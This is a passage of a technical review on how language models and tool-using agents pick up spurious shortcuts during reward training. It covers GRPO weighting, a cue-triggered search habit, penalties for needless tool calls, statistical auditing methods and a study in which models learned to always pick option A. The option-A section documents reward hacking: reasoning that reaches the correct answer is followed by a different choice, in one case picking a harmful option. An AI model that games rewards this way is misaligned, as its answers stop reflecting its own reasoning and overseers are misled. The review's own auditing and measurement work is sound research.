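A reward that gave partial credit for text close to the quotation changed the outcome. Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8%, although Qwen2-1.5B, which began at 0.3%, reached only 7%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. On a competition mathematics problem, another Qwen model began at 3.9% and stalled near 10% when only the final answer earned reward. With credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92%. A rate of 3.5% was enough for one task and 3.9% was not enough for the other, so there is no general threshold above which a model will learn. (The mathematics result comes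 from a single problem and 128 test samples.)

None of these tasks includes a competing rule. A model given an s-only prompt may also have an advantage over these models, because it already writes the required kind of text after other prompts and only has to learn when to write it.

### The claim that GRPO over-rewards lucky guesses

Rare successes get extra weight in GRPO. With rewards of 1 or 0, or of 1 or −1, a group with $n^+$ successes and $n^-$ failures gives the advantages

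$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$$

A single success among eight responses gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. Wang, Basu and colleagues argue in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) that this can teach a model to guess. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If a guess is the only success in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a reasoned answer would.

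Their argument assumes that the reward is binary, that each correct answer came from either reasoning or guessing, and that a large weight on a lucky guess makes guessing more common. The last assumption is doubtful because guesses also fail. In a large group with a success rate of $P$, the average advantage of a response that guesses among four options is

$$\frac{\tfrac14 - P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

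This is negative whenever the group as a whole does better than guessing. At $P=0.4$, it is about −0.31. The formula follows from GRPO's advantages and is not in the paper. Lucky guesses therefore add noise to the updates, but on average the updates reinforce guessing only if the model's other responses do worse than guesses.

The experiments don't isolate the effect either. Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary mathematics problems and tested partly on multiple choice. They class 56% of the training answers as easy enough to guess, but this includes any type of answer with a hit rate of at least 0.5%, and by their own figures the average hit rate over the whole training set is only about 1.5%. The ten most common answers are correct for 20.6% of the problems. They give this as the score for picking one of the ten at random, but a random pick would be right only about 2% of the time.

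Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%, but an existing variant of GRPO reached 36.3%. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The gain of about six points on SAT questions would be four questions if the test had 64, as the reported scores suggest. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the paper reports no repeated seeds, although the lead over GRPO persisted through training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether reasoning improved.

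GRPO's extra weight on rare successes helps the model learn from counter-examples. A model with a shortcut might succeed on one of eight attempts at an s-only prompt and seven of eight at any other prompt. GRPO gives each group's successes a total weight of 2.65. SignBalance gives them total weights of 1 and 7, so the counter-example counts a seventh as much as a prompt the model already handles well. If effective evidence is the limiting factor, switching from GRPO to SignBalance could make a shortcut harder to remove.

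### A theoretical argument that outcome rewards favour shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a more general reason to expect shortcuts from outcome rewards, which score only the final answer. They write $C$ for the features that a model needs for correct reasoning, $S$ for a shortcut feature, $R$ for the reward and $Z$ for what the model represents internally. Their first theorem has two assumptions:

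- On the training data, the reward is independent of $C$ once $S$ is known.
- $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$, measured by the number of examples that a randomly initialised model would need.

By the theorem, training is biased towards a representation $Z$ that depends only on $S$. It therefore carries no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ provides, so $I(Z;C \mid S)=0$.

The first assumption rules out informative counter-examples. In the film case, it holds at $p=0$, when the article fully predicts which text earns reward. At any higher $p$, the noun also helps predict this among prompts with the article, so the exact theorem no longer applies. Chen and colleagues allow for an approximate version but do not work out how much counter-evidence it tolerates.

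The second assumption resembles the extractability hypothesis, except that it measures difficulty from random initialisation, while fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model. The proof also assumes that training favours whichever solution is easier to learn. The final formula adds little, because anything calculated from $S$ alone contains no information beyond $S$. The theorem therefore restates the hypothesis formally more than it proves it.

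The argument also doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The model never samples a response in the proof, so the proof would apply equally to supervised training on final answers. It therefore can't explain why training on rewards might need more counter-examples than training on labels.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on error after a change in the data. If the shortcut holds on a fraction $\eta$ of the possible kinds of problem, and the model's average loss on the rest is at least $\delta$, its overall loss is at least $(1-\eta)\delta$, however many training examples it had. The theorem assumes that the model relies on the shortcut alone. It supports the point that more prompts of the same kind won't reveal the error, but it does not predict when a model will take the shortcut.

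Chen and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic in the prompt, for example by putting addition before multiplication, and tested models on 472 problems. Qwen2.5-7B trained with outcome rewards scored 79.2% under the normal rules and 43.6% under the changed ones. When trained with rewards for intermediate steps, it scored 81.1% and 73.4%. Two other models showed the same pattern. But the "shortcut" here is the habit of using the normal rules, which comes from pre-training, rather than a feature that accompanied the reward in fine-tuning. The main results also omit the models before fine-tuning, so they do not show whether outcome rewards strengthened the habit or left it unchanged.

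### Whether the training method matters

Training methods also differ in where the responses they train on come from. Shuieh and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with two preference methods, DPO and KTO, which do not depend on the model happening to sample a good response. The table covers four of the study's nine spurious patterns. It gives accuracy when the pattern appears in 10% and then 90% of the training data, averaged over three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

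| Spurious pattern in the correct responses | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words appear | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Mathematics: the answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Documents: the answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Documents: the response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

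DPO changed least in the last three rows, and SFT fell furthest on both document tasks. Preference methods may resist spurious patterns, or the difference may come from the training settings. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one, with learning rates several times lower. DPO and KTO may have picked up less of the pattern because they changed the model less. DPO's accuracy on documents was also low at both levels, so it had less room to fall.

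The patterns are mostly properties of the response, such as a word or a date, not of the prompt. Since all three methods learn from fixed responses, the study can't show what happens when a model has to find the right response by sampling.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar levels of success on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had lost less of their earlier ability than those trained with SFT, even without an explicit penalty for drift. A quadratic fit on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image task.

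Their explanation is that a model learning from its own samples tends to settle on a successful policy near its starting point, while SFT moves the model towards the responses in its training data. In the image task, SFT on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained model matched that model's results. The data therefore seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

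When the two features always occur together, the intended rule and the shortcut are equally far from the starting model, so staying close to that model doesn't by itself favour the intended rule. If there are counter-examples, the preference for small changes could even preserve a shortcut the starting model already uses, because correcting it requires a larger change. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting, not reliance on spurious features, so their results leave this question open.

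None of these studies compares supervised training with online reinforcement learning using the same starting model and the same prompts at several values of $p$. Cruz and colleagues' digit task would work well for this comparison because correct responses for the supervised runs are trivial to write. The experimenter would also need to record how often the model samples the rewarded response to s-only prompts. If training on rewards needs more counter-examples than supervised training only when those responses are rare, low effective evidence is a good explanation. If it needs more even when most groups contain both successes and failures, something else about training on rewards must be responsible.

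## Testing an agent that chooses between search and code

A GPT-2 model loses reward when it writes praise after "A movie review:", but an agent with tools can follow a shortcut without losing reward, because it may still answer correctly after a needless web search. Yang and colleagues trained such an agent to see whether irrelevant text in the prompt could come to trigger a tool call.

### The agent, the cues and the measure

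The agent started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, and was given a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Its 1,000 training questions were split evenly between Natural Questions (NQ), which contains factual questions that search helps to answer, and DeepMath, which contains mathematics problems suited to Python. A separate model, GPT-5 Nano, compared each final answer with the correct one. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of its tool calls.

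Training used GRPO with eight responses per question and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. It ran for 30 steps of 64 questions each, slightly less than two passes through the data.

In each run, Yang and colleagues attached one cue to every question of one kind. Three of the cues suggest searching: the line "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look up documents. The other three suggest code: the header of a Python notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the tag "[CODE]". When a search cue is attached to the factual questions, the target feature is that the question is factual, and the spurious feature is the cue.

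The test uses counterfactual pairs. For a question $x_c$ that doesn't need tool $T_s$, the measure is the rate at which the agent calls the tool with cue $a$ in the prompt, minus the rate without it:

$$\Delta\text{Tool} = \hat\pi(T_s \mid x_c, a) - \hat\pi(T_s \mid x_c)$$

Yang and colleagues trained the agent with search cues on NQ, then measured its searches on new DeepMath problems and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that it had not trained on. When they instead trained with code cues on DeepMath, they measured Python calls on NQ and on 2Wiki, another set of factual questions.

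The paper does not specify what the tool-call rates are percentages of. The accuracy scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 test questions. Many of the tool-call rates are not multiples of 0.2%, so they can't simply be the percentage of 500 questions on which the agent made a call. If they are percentages of all tool calls, a cue could raise the search rate just by making the agent use Python less.

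### The agent learned a shortcut to search but not to Python

The next table shows how often the agent searched on mathematics problems after training in which the factual questions included a search cue. The last column is from the control run, where the cue appeared only in the test.

| Cue | Test | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Difference | Difference in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
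| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |

Before training, none of the cues changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points, so pairing the cue with factual questions during training must account for most of the increase. Each run used one random seed, but the results of three separate runs moved in the same direction on both tests, so the shortcut itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

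The agent's search rate when it saw the cue was not near 100%, so it had not simply learned to search whenever the cue appeared. The question still affected its choice more than the cue did. Yang and colleagues do not report how often these agents searched on factual questions without the cue (the t-only group). If that rate fell, the agent had come to rely on the cue partly in place of the question. If it stayed high, the cue had become an additional trigger, as in the rule "$t$ or $s$".

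The code cues had little effect. The first line of a Python script produced the largest increase in Python calls on NQ, 5.2 points, but the same cue raised them by 3.4 points before training and by 4.1 in the control run.

Yang and colleagues then swapped the cues, attaching the code cues to factual questions and the search cues to mathematics. The table below summarises all four arrangements. Its last column gives the main run's difference minus the control run's, a calculation that isn't in the paper.

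| Cue suggests | Attached to | Measured | Difference | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Factual questions | Searches on mathematics | +7.7 to +39.2 | +6.7 to +37.8 |
| Code | Factual questions | Searches on mathematics | 0.0 to +3.5 | +0.1 to +5.7 |
| Code | Mathematics | Python calls on factual questions | −0.3 to +5.2 | −5.6 to +1.4 |
| Search | Mathematics | Python calls on factual questions | −1.2 to +2.2 | −3.4 to +2.7 |

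Yang and colleagues conclude from this pattern that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use, and that the shortcut is much stronger when the cue and the tool are related in meaning.

### Whether competence explains the asymmetry

Validation accuracy supports the first conclusion. On NQ it rose from about 45% to about 75% during training, while on DeepMath it stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent learned the factual task and formed a shortcut to search, but it made little progress in mathematics and formed no shortcut to Python.

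This difference may depend on how much the agent improved during training rather than on its final competence. On test questions without a cue, the control agent rose from 25.4% to 55.2% on NQ and slipped from 58.2% to 56.4% on DeepMath, so it finished about equally good at both. When searching starts to earn reward, the updates make a search more likely given everything in the prompt, including the cue.

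The paper also doesn't report how often the agent ran Python on the DeepMath problems. If the agent mostly solved them in text, the code cues always appeared with mathematics but seldom with a Python call, so the agent had little chance to connect the cues with using Python.

The test questions could also have produced the asymmetry. Training had just made searching the agent's habit on factual questions, so a Python call on NQ has to replace a search. Training had hardly changed how the agent worked on mathematics problems, so a weaker association may be enough to trigger a search there.

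Competence is therefore confounded with the choice of task, tool and test. The runs with search cues on mathematics don't separate these factors, although Yang and colleagues cite them in support. Those runs lacked both a well-learned tool and a related cue, so either explanation predicts no shortcut.

A cleaner test would keep the tool fixed and vary how well the agent has learned to use it. Testing checkpoints saved every five steps would show whether the cue's effect grows with accuracy on NQ. One could also train the agent on mathematics problems where Python raises accuracy as much as search did on NQ, then look for a shortcut to Python. Training lasted only 30 steps, so with more training the agent might have learned to use Python on DeepMath, and the shortcut with it.

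A model can develop a preference for a tool without practicing with it, from repeated exposure to its description alone. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, continued the pre-training of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with the description of one language-identification tool. The model went from choosing that tool over four equivalent ones 0.6% of the time to 12.8%, with no reward for using it. This doesn't refute the competence explanation, because a preference for a tool differs from a response to a cue.

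### Whether the cue has to suit the tool

The second conclusion rests on a better comparison, because the search cues and code cues accompanied the same factual questions, the agent learned the same tool with both, and the tests were the same. On GSM8K, the search cues raised the search rate by 9.5 to 39.2 points, while the code cues raised it by at most 0.5 points.

The contrast on DeepMath is less clear. The notebook header raised the search rate from 1.8% to 5.3%, which Yang and colleagues describe as marginal, but in the control run it lowered the rate from 2.4% to 0.2%. Training on the pairing therefore shifted the header's effect by 5.7 points, nearly as much as the 6.7 points for "[REFERENCE]", a cue that, unlike the header, suggests searching. Differences of this size are hard to interpret with one seed per run. Yang and colleagues report the untrained model's accuracy on DeepMath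 without a cue as 58.2% in the results for five cues and 55.0% in the results for the sixth, which gives some idea of the noise.

The code cues are also a poor baseline because they aren't neutral. A notebook header may steer the model towards Python and away from search, as the drop in the control run suggests. Comparing a cue that favours searching with one that discourages it will exaggerate the benefit of a good fit. Attaching a random string to the factual questions would show how strong a shortcut becomes when the cue has no relevant meaning.

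Yang and colleagues assigned the cues to tools by judgment and did not measure how well each cue fitted its tool. The relative effects of the search cues suggest that this judgment was not very precise. "[REFERENCE]" refers to looking something up more directly than answer tags do, yet the answer tags had almost three times its effect on DeepMath and only half its effect on GSM8K. The answer tags also came at the end of the prompt, while the other cues came at the beginning.

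Independent evidence suggests that a model's choice of tool depends on wording. Blankenstein and colleagues gave seven models sets of five interchangeable tools and measured seven properties that might predict which one a model would choose. The best predictor was the similarity in meaning between the user's question and the tool's description, but a linear model using all seven properties explained less than 40% of the variation. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which edits to a tool's description increased the tool's use more than tenfold. None of this required reinforcement learning, so the trained agent probably started with associations between words and tools that its rewards could strengthen.

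### What extractability leaves out

In the GPT-2 experiments, the explanation for shortcuts was how easily a model detects each feature. Yang and colleagues did not measure MDL, but their results suggest that ease of detection can't be the whole explanation. All six cues are fixed text in fixed positions, so a 7-billion-parameter model should learn to detect any of them from a few examples, and their MDLs would probably all be low. Yet when the cues accompanied the same factual questions, their effects on searching ranged from nothing to almost 40 points.

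MDL doesn't measure how easily a model learns to connect a feature to a particular action. A model might detect "[CODE]" and "[REFERENCE]" equally fast but learn "search after [REFERENCE]" much sooner than "search after [CODE]".

This distinction hardly arises in the film task, because neither "A" nor "film" has much to do with praise and the model has to learn the connection in both cases. In the score task, however, a high rating already tends to go with praise.

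An experimenter could extend the measurement to the agent's choice of tool, though nobody appears to have tried this. They would use questions where either tool would work, train a copy of the model to search when the cue is present and run Python when it is absent, and calculate the code length for the tool choices. Repeating this with a code cue would give a code length for each pairing of cue and tool.

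A shortcut formed even though the kind of question should also be easy to detect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can surely tell a factual question from a mathematics problem, whereas GPT-2 could hardly detect the target feature in the space-count case.

### How many counter-examples the agent needed

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the cue went with factual questions, using the answer tags. The second column gives the approximate share of training prompts that were mathematics problems with the cue. It is a range because the correlations they report fit both of the ways of building such a training set described earlier.

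| Correlation | Counter-examples | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | 5% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 10–11% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 15–18% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 20–25% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 25–33% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and absent at 70%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies a correlation only above some threshold. Both tests show the break in the same place, but they measured the same trained agents, so both would show zero if the run at 70% happened not to form the shortcut. The evidence for a threshold therefore comes from one cue and, in effect, from the difference between two runs with one seed each. Three runs at 70% and below all came out near zero, so it is fairly certain that the effect declines somewhere between 80% and 50%, but not where or how sharply.

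Supervised fine-tuning shows a more gradual pattern. The model Tülu 3 adds the phrase "I hope it is correct" to answers to two-part mathematics questions, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this habit to a set of training examples containing the phrase. Changing the number of examples with and without the phrase changed how often the model produced it. That fits the tendency of supervised training to match proportions in the data, whereas training on rewards pushes towards whichever response earns the highest reward. But the agent still used both search and code, with search rates of 10% to 25%.

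Comparing the shares of counter-examples that GPT-2 and the agent needed is misleading, because the counter-examples did not carry the same weight. For GPT-2, a share of 1% was enough in the film task and 5% in the score task, while the agent kept its shortcut at 10% or more.

When GPT-2 writes praise after "A movie review:", it gets the wrong sentiment and loses most of the reward. When the agent searches on a mathematics problem, it loses reward only if the search makes its answer worse. Suppose a needless search lowers the chance of a correct answer by $d$, and the agent searches on such problems with probability $v$. For a simple policy with one adjustable number for searching, the average push against it is proportional to

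$$v(1-v)\,d$$

If $d=0.1$, each counter-example pushes a tenth as hard as it would if searching always turned a right answer into a wrong one. A share of 10% then provides about as much evidence as 1% would in that case. If $d=0$, no number of counter-examples produces any push on average. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

The accuracy figures suggest that $d$ was often small. The web-index cue raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. In the run at 80% correlation, the answer tags lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 3.6 points, compared with 5.2 points for the control agent, which rarely searched. In the run at 100% correlation, however, the tags lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93.4% to 81.6%. That drop is larger than the rise in the search rate, so the searches may not have caused all of it.

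An unnecessary tool call can also reduce accuracy in other settings. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen model on GSM8K problems that it could usually solve unaided. Its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.7% when it had access to a Python interpreter.

If needless searches do so little harm, it is odd that 15% to 18% counter-examples removed the shortcut when 10% did not. Even a small harm may have been enough once counter-examples were common. Alternatively, the factual questions may have mattered more, because one of the two ways of lowering the correlation removes the cue from some of them. The agent then learns to search without the cue, which reduces the incentive to rely on it. Repeating the runs with and without these cue-free factual questions would distinguish the two explanations.

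### A reward for necessary tool calls

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to make needless calls expensive. For each call, GPT-5 Nano received the question, the name of the tool and the agent's input to it, and judged whether a competent model could answer correctly without the tool. The agent lost 0.5 for each call judged unnecessary:

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls})$$

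A correct answer with two unnecessary searches gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. The penalty also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every answer is right, because the rewards can still differ. If one of eight correct responses includes an unnecessary search, its reward is 0.5 and its advantage is −2.65, while the others each have an advantage of +0.38. A penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would give the same advantages here, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The size of the penalty matters only when the rewards also differ for other reasons.

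With this reward, the cue raised the search rate by no more than 0.3 points in any of the six tests. Accuracy on GSM8K with the cue present rose from 81.6–86.4% to 91.8–92.8%.

It isn't clear why this worked. If every factual training question still carried the cue, as in the main runs, then "search after the cue" and "search on factual questions" led to the same calls on every training question. The judge would have penalised both rules equally, so the new reward would have distinguished between them no better than the old one.

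Perhaps the penalty for occasional searches on mathematics trained the agent to avoid searching there so strongly that the cue could no longer make it search. Alternatively, the judge may have marked many of the factual searches as unnecessary, since a competent model knows many facts, and the agent would then have learned to search less in general.

The published results can't rule out that the agent stopped searching altogether. Yang and colleagues report the reward's effects only on mathematics problems, where the right number of searches is zero, so an agent that never searches would do just as well. To support their claim that the reward preserves task performance, they would also need to report results on NQ, where training with search had raised accuracy by about 30 points.

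*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use also suppressed calls that the models needed. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each call avoided on hard tasks lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call avoided on easy tasks. A prompt is less precise than a judge, but a judge that often labels useful searches unnecessary would have a similar effect.

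Much therefore depends on the judge, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often its verdicts were right. Its instructions refer to "a competent model", which may know things that a 7-billion-parameter agent does not. If the question the judge receives includes the cue, the cue might also influence its verdict.

Researchers can measure whether a tool is necessary by testing the agent itself. Sun and colleagues made each model answer without tools and labelled a tool necessary if the model failed. A linear probe on the model's activations before it began to answer predicted this label with scores of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ToolVision* (2026) compares a model's success with and without tools before reinforcement learning, and adds a reward for successful tool use only on questions where the tools made a difference. Both approaches need extra samples for every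 question, but neither relies on another model's estimate of what the agent can do.

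## Checking which rule a trained model follows

In the experiments so far, the experimenter planted the spurious feature and knew what to look for. Someone checking a finished model often doesn't know which feature, if any, the model relies on. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List properties of the training prompts that predict which response earned the reward.
2. For each property, write counterfactual pairs (the same prompt with and without it).
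3. Give both versions to the model and record how often it produces the response that the shortcut would call for, as well as whether its final answer is right.
4. Repeat this on the model as it was before training on rewards, and compare.

Part of the first step is counting. For the film labels, counting opening words would immediately turn up "A". Length, source, template, formatting and the order of answer options are also worth counting, but counting covers only the properties somebody thought to check.

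Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use a language model to propose properties that might sway a model's decisions. They sort a task's inputs into ten clusters, show the language model three inputs from each, and test each property it proposes with counterfactual pairs. Across seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions, they found effects of about 1.5 to 6 percentage points from properties that the models rarely cited in their reasoning. QwQ-32B, for example, favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no language preference. These effects may not come from reinforcement learning, but the same search would work on a model trained with it. An auditor who has the training data can also check whether each proposed property correlated with the reward.

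The search can still miss a cue that the language model never proposes. To measure how often the tests miss cues they do cover, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour particular properties. The procedure found 34 of the 40 planted biases and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. Learned shortcuts may be weaker than explicit instructions, so the procedure would probably find a smaller share of them.

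It is hard to write pairs that differ only in the property being tested. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed properties because a judge model found that the edits changed something else. Comparing answers with and without the cue can also understate how much the model relies on it, because the model might have given the cued answer anyway. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) test cues that point to a particular answer by making the cue point first to one wrong answer and then to another. They count the model as influenced if its answer follows the cue both times.

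As in the tool-use experiments, a cue can change a model's behaviour with little effect on its accuracy, and the cue may already have influenced behaviour to some extent before the model was trained on rewards. If the auditor can train a control model without the correlation, it is a better comparison than the model from before reward training.

### How much of a difference could be chance

Suppose an agent searches on 120 of 300 mathematics questions when the prompt contains a certain tag, and on 96 of the same questions without it. The difference is 8 percentage points. If the two rates came from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 3.9 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.3 to 15.7 points.

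Because both rates come from the same questions, the auditor can do better by counting the questions on which the agent's behaviour changed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models, and it works equally well for one model given two prompts. Let $n_{\text{on}}$ be the number of questions on which the agent searched only with the tag, and $n_{\text{off}}$ the number on which it searched only without it. For $n$ questions and yes-or-no outcomes, the difference and its standard error are approximately

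$$d = \frac{n_{\text{on}} - n_{\text{off}}}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n_{\text{on}} + n_{\text{off}}}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

In this invented example, if the tag started a search on 30 questions and stopped one on 6, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval runs from 4.2 to 11.8 points. With the same rates of change, the margin would be about ±2.1 points for 1,000 questions and ±1.3 for 2,500. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to find a large shortcut, but not to rule out one with an effect of only two or three points.

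Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if changes in either direction were equally likely. For a split of 30 to 6, the probability is about 0.00007. An auditor who tests 50 harmless cues at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of cues, which lowers it to 0.001. The 30 to 6 result is still significant at that level.

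These calculations assume independent questions. If the 300 prompts are 100 questions in three wordings each, the standard error could be up to 1.7 times as large. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also compares two sets of samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. Averaging several responses per question also reduces noise. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, since that changes the behaviour under study.

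The fourth step of the audit adds more uncertainty. If the tag already raised the earlier model's search rate by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5, then training added an estimated 4 more points. If the two errors are independent, the interval for that increase runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points. The auditor could be confident that the trained model responds to the tag but not that training strengthened the response.

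Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose three runs with different random seeds give cue effects of 2, 8 and 20 points, each with a standard error of 2. The last two models clearly respond to the cue, but the 95% interval for the average effect of this kind of training is about −13 to 33 points, because three such different runs give little basis for predicting a fourth. Claims about the training data or the algorithm therefore need several runs, although one run is enough to decide whether to deploy that model.

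How much fine-tuning runs really differ depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT repeatedly. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. Runs with similar scores on an ordinary test set can also generalise very differently, as *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports for 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT.

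### When the correct answer was always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, tested for a shortcut that accuracy on the training prompts could not reveal. They turned 1,266 school-level mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A in the biased training set, but could be any of the four options in the control set. The reward was correct for both sets.

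In one study, researchers trained ten Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with GRPO, using three random seeds and updating only small sets of weights added to each model. They rewarded the format and the chosen option, but not the reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it about 99% of the time after biased training, compared with 33% after control training, and its accuracy was 26% instead of 67%. Llama 3.1 8B chose it 94% of the time after biased training, compared with 26% after control training, and its accuracy was 31% instead of 82%. With 135 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 31% is about 8 points, so chance can't explain differences this large. The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy, but size didn't determine the outcome across families,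 since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still learned to choose A.

The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut. In the first stage, the models answered with only a letter, and in the second they answered before giving their reasoning. They could work through the problem before answering only in the third stage. The models could therefore learn to choose A when solving the problem was hardest, but Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a version without the early stages. The shortcut is also unusually simple, since it gives the same answer to every prompt.

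A model can have the same accuracy whether it can no longer solve the problems or solves them and then chooses a different option. Mishra and colleagues therefore measured how often the reasoning reached the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. In one response, a Qwen2.5-3B model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, then chose A, which was 3. The next table shows these mismatches as a percentage of test questions, averaged over seeds. The first figure in each cell comes from a program that compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and the second comes from GPT-4.1-mini acting as a judge.

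| Model | Control training | Biased training | Biased, then unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 11.4 | 28.6 / 42.7 | 17.8 / 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 / 5.7 | 19.3 / 65.9 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 / 2.5 | 1.7 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 / 2.2 | 15.6 / 29.1 | 1.2 / 11.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7 / 31.1 | 9.9 / 26.9 | 5.4 / 28.6 |

Both measures rose sharply in three of these models, but by very different amounts. If Qwen2.5-3B always chose A, it would be wrong on about three quarters of the questions. The judge's figure would then imply that its reasoning was correct on nearly nine tenths of those questions, while the program's figure would imply about a quarter. The program misses a correct calculation if another number follows it, and the judge may credit loose reasoning as a correct solution. The judge found mismatches in 31% of responses from the Gemma control,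 which had no reason to prefer A, so comparing a model's rate with the control's is more informative than the rate alone.

A low rate of answers that contradict the model's own correct reasoning is also ambiguous. The model may not be using the shortcut, or it may be too weak at mathematics to produce correct reasoning.

The bias toward option A spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after control training. Mishra and colleagues also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. This counterfactual pair shows that the model was following position rather than a preference for the harmful option. All 50 samples came from one prompt, so they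 don't show how often the model would make harmful choices elsewhere.

Finally, the biased models received 200 more steps of GRPO on the unbiased questions. Some lost the bias, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose mismatches almost disappeared, but others kept much of it. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, compared with 72% to 80% before the extra training. On the prompt about killing, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the harmful option 70% of the time when it was A.

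The habit of choosing A may persist partly because a model that chooses A 99% of the time rarely samples the correct option when it isn't A, so training provides little effective evidence against the habit. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why the habit persists mainly on subjects other than mathematics. An auditor who only checked that accuracy on mathematics had recovered could miss the habit.

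### Whether the written reasoning reveals a shortcut

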